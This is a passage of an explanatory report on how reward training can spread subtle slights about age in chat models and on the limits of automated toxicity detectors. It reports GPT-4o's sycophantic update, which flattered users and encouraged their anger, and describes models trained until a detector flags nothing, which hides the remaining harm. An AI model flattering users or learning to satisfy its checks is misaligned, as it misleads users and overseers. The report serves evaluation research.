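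OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage their anger. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

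Adding a new reward can reverse a ranking even if the original reward still ranks the replies correctly. Suppose the primary reward lowers the score of a demeaning reply by 0.2 points, and the reward based on user feedback raises it by 0.5 because the reply is friendlier. If user feedback makes up 20% of the total reward, the reply's score falls by 0.06 points. At 40%, it rises by 0.08. With β at 0.05, a slight that initially appeared in 2% of replies would appear in 0.6% at the lower weight and 9% at the higher one.

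OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the GPT-4o update. Automated tests and trials with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users who liked it. Its release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI's account is an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it does not show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed.

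A reward can also spread an unintended habit, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains. After GPT-5.1 launched, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175%. Investigators linked the increase to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the goblin mentions.

The source was a reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, not feedback from users. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, this reward gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers to the same problem without those words. Developers had applied the reward only with the Nerdy instructions, but the words also became more common without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. Some of the model's outputs then entered the data for later training, and GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause.

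Neither case involved toxicity, but a reward meant to make replies warmer or more candid could spread a habit of making assumptions about older people in much the same way. That habit would be harder to notice. Employees and users could recognise a goblin immediately, and investigators could search for the word, but slights about age have no fixed wording to search for.

### Why users rarely report a slight

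The applicant never sees reply A, and an employer who agrees with the slight has no reason to object to it. This is an inference rather than a measured result, but the effect on a reward based on thumbs ratings is easy to illustrate.

Suppose 1,000 employers receive reply B, and 40 click thumbs-up and 10 click thumbs-down. Another 1,000 receive reply A. Of these, 100 notice the slight and mind it, and 10 of those click thumbs-down. The other 900 enjoy the interview questions, so 54 of them click thumbs-up, while 9 click thumbs-down. In total, reply A receives 54 thumbs-up and 19 thumbs-down.

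A scores higher than B, 35 to 30, if the reward is thumbs-up minus thumbs-down, but lower, 74% to 80%, if the reward is the share of clicks that are positive. Whether training encourages the slight therefore depends on how the clicks are counted, and a developer looking at the totals would not know that a slight was involved.

Users' next messages contain more detail, but they are hard to interpret. A user who answers reply A with "make it shorter" has a complaint unrelated to age. One who says "thanks, I'll use those questions" appears to approve of the whole reply. Even "that's not fair" could refer to the remark about the applicant or to the model's criticism of the user's plan. Using such messages directly as rewards would mix these reasons together.

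### A stronger drift penalty

Raising β is the simplest way to limit the damage. In the first example, raising it from 0.05 to 0.2 reduces the share of slights from 89% to 8.4%. But it limits good changes just as much. If 2% of the starting model's replies contained a useful warning about age discrimination that scored 0.3 points higher, the warning would also appear in only 8.4% of replies at a β of 0.2.

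In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a stronger penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. It did not improve quality for the same amount of drift, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The average divergence can also hide a serious change on one topic. Raising the share of slights from 2% to 29% adds only 0.55 to the divergence on the hiring question. If such questions make up 1% of prompts, they add 0.0055 to the overall average. A developer monitoring that average would see almost no change. A penalty strong enough to prevent the increase in slights would also restrict the model on every other topic.

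### Fresh labels and audits

A better approach is to collect new human judgements on the latest model's replies and retrain the reward model on them as training continues. This addresses the problem of unfamiliar replies and provides more evidence about slights as they spread. When 2% of replies contain a slight, about 4% of random pairs have one in exactly one reply, and that figure rises to about 41% when 29% of replies contain a slight.

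Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, raises the final gold score by b × d × ln k. In the earlier example, four rounds would add about 1.9 points at the original peak, more than doubling the score there. This estimate may be too high because it assumes that each round follows the same curve. The researchers also expect the formula to fail when rounds become too short.

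New labels help only if raters recognise the problem. If 57% still choose the reply with the slight when asked which is better, the new reward model will learn the same mistake from more data. Raters therefore need a separate question about harm. Developers also need to check any data that earlier versions of the chat model generated, or the new version can learn the habit again by imitation, as happened with the goblins.

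Audits should concentrate on high-scoring replies, because training makes these more common. Auditors can follow the method of the goblin investigation by collecting several replies to the same prompt, having people mark the ones that contain a slight, and comparing the scores that each reward gave to marked and unmarked replies. This can reveal that the safety reward works but the reward from user feedback cancels it out.

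Choosing prompts by topic greatly reduces the number of replies a rater has to read in an audit. Suppose 29% of replies to hiring questions now contain a slight, and a rater notices 40% of slights. Reading about 25 of those replies gives a 95% chance of noticing at least one. If hiring questions make up 1% of all prompts and slights occur nowhere else, the rater would have to read about 2,600 randomly sampled replies for the same chance.

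Auditors also need the authority to delay a release. In the GPT-4o case, some testers noticed something was wrong, but OpenAI released the update anyway. It has since committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behavior, even when user trials look good.

### Tests kept out of training

Developers also need a test that they never use as a reward. Otherwise, a better result may mean only that the chat model has learned to satisfy the test. Welbl and colleagues took a step in this direction by filtering outputs with one classifier and grading them with another. But both classifiers were trained on people's labels of online comments, so they could easily have made some of the same mistakes. Separate human judgements would have been more independent.

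A test can lose its value even if no model trains on it. Suppose a developer compares 20 equally good versions of a chat model, using a test with a standard error of two percentage points. The highest-scoring version will score about 3.7 points above its true level on average, by chance. Testing the chosen version on new examples removes this bias.

The test should include ordinary requests about people who aren't in the conversation, using prompts that are identical except for one detail, such as age or dialect. Direct questions about stereotypes are still worth asking, but Hofmann and colleagues found that models can answer them well while still judging people by their dialect. The test also needs harmless discussions of the same groups, to catch needless refusals.

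## Automated toxicity detectors: what they miss and what they wrongly flag

People can't read all of a chat model's replies, so developers rely on automated detectors to check them. Most of these detectors were trained on the same kinds of human judgements as reward models, so they may miss the same slights.

### Three kinds of detector

The three kinds of detector in current use differ mainly in where their definition of toxicity comes from.

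A trained classifier learns its definition of toxicity from labeled examples, and the developer chooses the score above which a text counts as toxic. Classifiers are fast and take little compute, but changing the definition requires collecting new labels and retraining.

A guard model's definition of harmful text comes from safety categories or written rules. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes how some guard models are much easier to inspect than others. Meta's LlamaGuard 3 checks text against 14 hazard categories and returns a verdict with the category. WildGuard was trained on 13 kinds of harm but gives only yes-or-no answers, so a developer can't see which kind caused a flag. Google's ShieldGemma reads a written policy in its prompt and returns the probability that a text violates it.

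The third kind is a general language model, such as GPT-4o, with a written policy in its prompt. Developers can change the policy in minutes and ask the model to explain each verdict. However, each check costs more, and small changes in the prompt's wording can change the verdict.

The choice of threshold can matter as much as the choice of detector. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) varied the threshold for several detectors. Detoxify, an open classifier, performed almost the same over a wide range of thresholds, while another classifier, HSBERT, performed much worse outside a narrow range.

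### The end of the Perspective API

Google's Perspective API, the classifier behind many of the toxicity scores in published research, will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* from Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it. Jigsaw accepted requests for access and higher usage limits only until February 2026, and it will not help users move to another tool.

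*Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) found 241 research papers that used or discussed Perspective API. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 29 to filter training data and 50 to study online discussion. Another 83 used it as a baseline for other detectors, and 18 critiqued it.

After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to score a new model on the scale those papers used. If Perspective flagged 8% of an old model's replies and another detector flags 5% of a new model's, the difference could come entirely from the change of detector. Researchers can compare the two models only if they kept the old model's replies and can score both sets with the new detector.

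Researchers who still have access to Perspective could score one large collection of texts with both Perspective and its replacement, and publish both sets of scores. At the free limit of one request per second, 100,000 texts would take about 28 hours. The collection should include implicit toxicity, because the scores may differ on insinuations even if they match on insults.

Perspective scores were hard to reproduce even before the announcement. Becker and colleagues could not tell whether Perspective's underlying model had changed since the study they were repeating. An open classifier that researchers can download and archive avoids both problems.

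### Tests on social-media posts

*SoftHateBench* tests whether detectors recognize hostile arguments in polite language. Its 4,745 items cover 28 target groups, and each item has three versions. The first argues against the group in neutral wording, the second refers to the group indirectly, and the third also veils the hostility. For comparison, the benchmark includes 4,745 comments from earlier collections that are more recognizably hateful. The table shows the percentage that each kind of detector caught.

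| Detectors | Recognizable hate | Neutral wording | Group named indirectly | Hostility also veiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three trained classifiers | 57.3 | 16.8 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| Three guard models | 70.4 | 35.1 | 37.7 | 17.8 |
| Four small open general models | 91.1 | 65.0 | 45.0 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5 mini | 87.3 | 53.1 | 33.9 | 37.2 |
| All twelve | 76.8 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |

The open general models score higher than the guard models in every column. This doesn't show that they are better detectors, because the main test has no harmless texts and a model that flagged everything would score 100%.

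Some of the items may not be hateful enough to count as misses. Three annotators checked 500 items in each version, and a majority could infer a hostile position in 85%, 76% and, for the most veiled version, 64% of them. The average detector flagged 21.2% of the most veiled version. Even if all those flags fell within that 64%, the detector would have caught only a third of the hostile items.

The researchers also tested adding the argument's unstated premise to the prompt. On the most veiled version, this raised the share of items caught by the small general model Qwen3-4B from 23.0% to 92.4%. Also adding the general rule that connects the premise to the hostile conclusion raised it to 94.2%. The researchers conclude that the models can recognize hostility but fail to work out the missing steps.

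That is plausible, but the added premise is a hostile claim about the group, so the model may have reacted to it as it would to an open insult. For reply A, the equivalent would be adding "older people learn slowly" and asking again. General reasoning ability did not solve the problem in this test. GPT-OSS-20B, which often reasons before it answers, caught 48.9% of the neutrally worded items, while the much smaller Gemma 3 4B caught 73.5%.

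Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, measured both kinds of error. They ran five open systems on short test statements that native-speaking experts had written or checked in eleven languages. Each language had about 140 hateful statements without slurs, profanity or explicit insults, and about 900 harmless look-alikes, such as statements that quote hate to condemn it. They ran the guard models on all the hateful statements but, in most languages, on only a sample of about 420 look-alikes. The table gives percentages for English and Arabic.

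| System | Implicit hate missed, English | Look-alikes flagged, English | Implicit hate missed, Arabic | Look-alikes flagged, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 60.7 | 52.7 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Trained classifier | 42.1 | 51.8 | 51.7 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 15.0 | 41.3 | 49.7 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 8.6 | 26.2 | 63.4 | 28.7 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 0.7 | 60.7 | 15.9 | 69.0 |

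PolyGuard missed almost no implicit hate in English, but it also flagged most of the harmless statements that resembled it. The keyword list flagged very few harmless statements in Arabic because it recognized almost nothing in that language. Either system could look good to someone who saw only how often it missed hate or only how often it flagged harmless statements.

Sabadin and colleagues also measured how well each system ranked hateful statements above harmless ones, a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. They compared this with the accuracy of individual native speakers, averaged over the hateful and harmless cases. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than the native speakers. The best English result was PolyGuard's 0.87, compared with 0.99 for the native speakers.

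Developers built the three guard models to judge requests to a chat model under a broad safety policy, not to moderate hate speech. Guard models might reasonably flag a quotation of hateful language as a risky request, so their high false alarm rates don't show how they would perform on the task they were built for.

A third test, in *No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), used real replies to corrections that users of the Chinese platform Weibo had attached to misleading posts. Ten models checked for toxicity in 2,000 comments, including 67 toxic ones that supported the correction. On average, they detected 36.4% of those 67.

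Two older machine-learning methods caught none of the 67 comments, which lowered the average. The other eight models caught about 46% on average. The six large language models among them caught 42.9% of toxic comments that supported the correction and 65.5% of those that opposed it. With only 67 comments, the 42.9% figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the size of the gap is uncertain. These comments could be openly abusive, so this isn't a direct test of implicit toxicity. But the result suggests that a supportive message can make toxicity harder for a model to detect, and reply A also supports the person reading it.

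### Tests on text written by models

A chat reply is usually longer and more polished than a social-media comment, so detectors may perform differently on it. Becker and colleagues ran nine detectors on an existing collection of 7,838 texts from six language models, and most of them on a set of human-written comments as well. They report the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of a detector's flags that are correct:

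F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Detector | GPT-3.5 text | GPT-4 text | Human-written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.909 | 0.746 | 0.663 |
| OpenAI's omni-Moderation | 0.941 | 0.658 | 0.520 |
| Perspective | 0.933 | 0.613 | 0.484 |
| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 0.913 | 0.608 | 0.593 |

All nine detectors had lower F1 scores on text from GPT-4 than on text from GPT-3.5. Becker and colleagues take this as evidence that detectors need to adapt to newer models. However, F1 also depends on how much of the text is hateful, and about 72% of the GPT-3.5 texts were hateful, compared with 30% of the GPT-4 texts. A detector with 90% recall and a 20% false-positive rate on both sets would have an F1 of 0.91 on the GPT-3.5 texts and 0.76 on the GPT-4 texts. TweetHate's F1 fell by almost exactly this much. Perspective and omni-Moderation fell further, so GPT-4's hateful text may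 also be somewhat harder to detect. The comparison with human-written text could have the same problem.

The collection also differs from ordinary chat. Its creators prompted the models for negative, neutral or positive statements about 34 identity groups, sometimes with instructions meant to bypass the models' safeguards. No prompt asked for help with hiring, as a chat user might. When Becker and colleagues generated a new collection, GPT-4, GPT-OSS and GPT-5 nano produced no hateful text, so the new collection can't be used to measure how much hateful text from those models a detector would catch.

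The closest evidence for replies like A is still the 2023 study by Wen and colleagues, in which existing detectors missed most of the toxic replies in the hardest test set. A better test would use ordinary requests and full-length answers from current models, some containing a demeaning clause. It would also need a clean version of each answer to measure false alarms.

### Harmless text that detectors flag

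Members of some groups use slurs for their own group to express pride or friendship. These reclaimed slurs are offensive words used with an inoffensive meaning, the reverse of reply A.

Chance and Chang tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the systems' agreement with the annotators' majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Most systems agreed least with the annotators on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs.

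About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and omni-Moderation did better, and only when the prompt defined the two kinds of use.

Part of the disagreement may come from the design of the test. The annotators answered assuming that the author belonged to the group, and a guard model given only the post lacks that information. WildGuard also screens for harmful requests to a chatbot, and the posts weren't requests. But a platform that used it to screen posts would still have removed every reclaimed use in this collection.

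Defining reclaimed use in the prompt improved GPT-4o, omni-Moderation and Gemma 2, but made Llama 3 and WildChat less accurate. Adding a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy stating that reclaimed language was not a violation lowered the average probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed uses. It also lowered it by 0.06 for derogatory ones, which raises the risk of missing real abuse. LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard could not be corrected this way in the test, because their outputs did not vary with the prompt.

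The names of groups can also trigger false alarms. In one test by Becker and colleagues, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, so only 15% of its flags were right. A typical false alarm across the detectors was a cheerful statement by someone who was glad to be gay. The problem did not appear in the original study's results. Becker and colleagues suspect the thresholds they chose to maximize F1, since a threshold that works well on average can work very badly for one group.

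General language models can also score the same statement differently when only the group it mentions changes. *When to Invoke* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction that substitutes different groups into a sentence and measures how much the model's scores vary. If they vary a lot, a second prompt tells the model to judge the meaning without regard to the group and to keep all the scores within 0.02 of each other.

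Ren and colleagues report that this makes the scores more consistent. But the model was prompted to give nearly equal scores, so the smaller spread may show only that it followed the instruction. The model could give every version of a demeaning sentence the same low score and still look fair. Equal scores may also sometimes be wrong, because some stereotypes apply to one group and not another. For example, a remark about patience with software implies something about older people that it wouldn't imply about people in their twenties.

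### How many flags are correct

Subtle toxicity is rare in chat replies, so a detector with a low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms. For example, if 50 of 10,000 replies are toxic, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless replies produces about 100 false alarms and at most 50 correct flags.

| Detector | Toxic replies caught, of 50 | Harmless replies flagged, of 9,950 | Share of flags that are correct |
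|---|---|---|---|
| 40% recall, 1% false-positive rate | 20 | About 100 | 17% |
| 80% recall, 5% false-positive rate | 40 | About 498 | 7% |

The second detector catches twice as many toxic replies but produces five times as many false alarms. The first detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.2% for half of its flags to be correct, and the second would need a rate of about 0.4%.

Which detector is better depends on what happens to the flagged replies. If the product blocks them automatically, the second detector would withhold nearly 500 harmless answers to protect users from 40 toxic ones. If people review them, the second detector leaves 538 of the 10,000 replies to read. But a reviewer who notices only 40% of slights, as in the earlier example, would confirm 16 of the 40 toxic replies. With the first detector, the same reviewer would read 120 replies and confirm 8 as toxic.

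Accuracy is a poor measure when toxic text is uncommon. A detector that flagged nothing would be right about 99.5% of these replies. Toxic comments were more common in the data Fan and colleagues used, but the two older methods they tested were still right about 79% of the time while labeling more than 99% of the comments non-toxic.

A low overall false-positive rate can also hide a high rate on one kind of harmless reply. Suppose 2% of harmless replies discuss a group in ways that resemble toxicity, such as a warning about age discrimination. If a detector flags 26% of those, the rate at which the larger Qwen3Guard flagged English look-alikes, and 0.5% of all other harmless replies, its overall false-positive rate is about 1%. About half of its false alarms come from that 2% of replies. A developer who blocked flagged replies would keep nearly all the other harmless replies but remove about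 a quarter of the ones that resemble toxicity.

Developers therefore need to measure two false-positive rates. A random sample of ordinary replies shows how many false alarms to expect in use, and a set of harmless texts that resemble toxic ones shows which subjects the false alarms will affect. Sabadin and colleagues report rates only for harmless texts that resemble toxic ones, so applying those rates to all 10,000 replies would greatly overstate the number of false alarms.

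### Why a detector can't certify a model trained on similar labels

A detector can't show that a chat model is safe if a developer has trained the model until that detector flags none of its replies. The training removes the toxicity that the detector recognizes and leaves the rest.

Suppose 200 of a model's 10,000 replies contain a slight, and a detector catches 10% of slights with no false alarms. It flags 20 replies, so the model appears 99.8% safe when the true figure is 98%. The developer then trains the model until the detector flags nothing. If training removes only the slights the detector recognized, 180 remain. The model now appears 100% safe, but the true figure is 98.2%.

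Knowing the detector's recall before training doesn't let the developer estimate how many slights remain afterward. Before training, the developer could divide the 20 flags by the 10% recall and correctly estimate 200 slights. After training, the detector flags nothing, so the same calculation gives zero. That estimate is wrong because training removed every slight the detector could catch, so its recall on the remaining slights has dropped from 10% to zero.

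Using a different detector for the final check helps only if it makes different mistakes. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, show how easily the two can overlap. They repeated an earlier experiment that steers a language model as it writes, using two copies of the model with further training. One copy learned from non-toxic comments and the other from toxic ones. The probability of each possible next word becomes proportional to

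P(word) × (P₁(word) / P₂(word))^1.5

P is the original model's probability, P₁ is the probability from the copy trained on non-toxic comments, and P₂ is the probability from the copy trained on toxic ones. If P₁ is 0.01 and P₂ is 0.04, the multiplier is (0.01/0.04)^1.5, or 0.125, so the word becomes much less likely. If the two copies give a word the same probability, the multiplier is 1 and the steering doesn't penalize it. That could easily happen with each word in "people that age", since all three are common in harmless comments.

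The comments came from a Jigsaw dataset, and Surana and colleagues scored the results with Jigsaw's Perspective. Jigsaw's *Research* page describes a public competition based on about two million comments from a platform called Civil Comments. This doesn't establish that Perspective was trained on exactly the same comments, but the steering and the scoring depended on similar judgements about online comments.

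| Model and prompts | Outputs that Perspective scored below 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Original model, fragments of web text | 95.8% |
| Steered model, fragments of web text | 100% |
| Steered model, prompts meant to draw out implicit hate | 98.5% |

Surana and colleagues treat the first kind of prompt as a test of explicit toxicity and the second as a test of implicit toxicity. They interpret the drop from 100% to 98.5% as a sign that steering works less well against implicit hate. The comparison can't support this interpretation, because they don't report how the original model did on the second set of prompts. They also let the model write up to 30 tokens (words or word fragments) on the second set, instead of 20, which gave it more chances to produce something toxic.

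The 98.5% figure is the share of outputs that Perspective scored below 0.5, so any insinuation that Perspective missed counts as safe. Surana and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective may be poor at detecting implicit hate and may wrongly flag African American English. They recommend adding other classifiers and human annotation.

Human annotation is the more important of the two, and it should include a random sample of the outputs that Perspective didn't flag. This experiment used GPT-2 Small, which has only 117 million parameters, so its results are weak evidence about current chat models, but the circularity doesn't depend on model size.

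### Missing context and long conversations

Sometimes a message's text doesn't contain enough information to classify it correctly. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of a message asking a child to keep a conversation secret from a parent. It could come from an adult stranger or from a sibling planning a surprise present. Any detector that takes only the message as input must give both cases the same score.

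Like an AI judge, a detector needs the whole conversation to assess reply A. But this exposes more private speech to automated analysis, a drawback that Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge for any system that relies on context.

Long conversations make both kinds of error worse. If a detector checks each reply separately, with a 1% false-positive rate and independent errors, it will wrongly flag at least one reply in about 18% of harmless conversations with 20 replies. It could also miss harm that builds up gradually. A chat model might suggest extra patience for an older applicant in one reply, a trial period in another and lower pay in a third. Each suggestion could be reasonable alone, but together they show that the model has assumed the applicant will do badly.

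The harm in grooming, coercion and scams often develops over many messages. Scoring the entire conversation could reveal this pattern, but there is little evidence on how well current detectors do this. Sabadin and colleagues found no public test in any language that pairs harmful and harmless versions of these conversations.

### Other languages and changing code words

More capable guard models improve detection more in some languages than in others. Sabadin and colleagues measured the probability that a system ranks an implicitly hateful statement above a harmless look-alike, where 0.5 is chance. Averaged over nine languages, this probability was 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard and 0.81 for both the larger version and PolyGuard. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi written in Latin letters it stayed at 0.54, even though PolyGuard's training data covered both Arabic and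 Hindi.

Small differences in measured error rates between languages may be due to chance. If a detector had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and researchers tested 100 cases per language, the highest and lowest measured rates would still differ by about nine percentage points on average. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that about 200 cases per language would give an 80% chance of detecting one language with an error rate ten points higher than the rest. Researchers need that many cases for each kind of error.

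A larger test can't solve the problem of code words, because their meanings change after developers have trained the detector. A classifier needs new labeled examples to learn a new euphemism. A developer can add the term to the prompt of a general model, or of a guard model that accepts a written policy, but somebody has to notice the term first. People miss indirect references too. In *SoftHateBench*, a majority of three annotators could identify the target group in 99.8% of items that named it, but in only 75.6% of those that referred to it indirectly.

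One guard model, Qwen3Guard-4B, caught 27.7% of the neutrally worded items that named the group, but 70.8% when the same arguments referred to the group indirectly. It seems to have reacted to the indirect wording more than to the hostility. If so, it might also flag harmless uses of those indirect terms, but the benchmark has no harmless texts to test this.

Sabadin and colleagues recommend regularly replacing test cases, because harmful vocabulary changes faster than the behavior behind it. However, new cases may be easier or harder than the old ones, so keeping some old cases would help developers tell whether a change in the score comes from the detector or the test.

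### Contested labels

All these results depend on labels that people may dispute. In the French part of the multilingual study, annotators labeled 55% of the officially harmless look-alikes as hateful, so their measured accuracy was only 0.70. The two larger guard models scored higher, at 0.80 and 0.79, but they had similar scores in Spanish, where annotators reached 0.93. The models' lead in French therefore reflects the annotators' disagreement with the test's official labels rather than unusually good detection.

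Using an AI judge to supply the labels can hide such disagreements. Becker and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to label most of their new collection, after checking it against human labels on 7,838 older texts. The labels matched on 86.4% of those texts. In 748 of the 1,066 disagreements, people had labeled the text harmless and GPT-5 mini labeled it hateful. If a detector had the same tendency, some of its false alarms would be scored as correct. OpenAI's omni-Moderation ranked first on every measure in the new collection, and Becker and colleagues suggest this is probably because the judge was also an OpenAI model.

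When readers disagree, a detector's score can mean two things. A score of 0.4 for reply A might mean that about 40% of people would find the remark demeaning. It might also mean that the detector can't detect what "people that age" implies, in which case collecting more opinions would show that the score was wrong.
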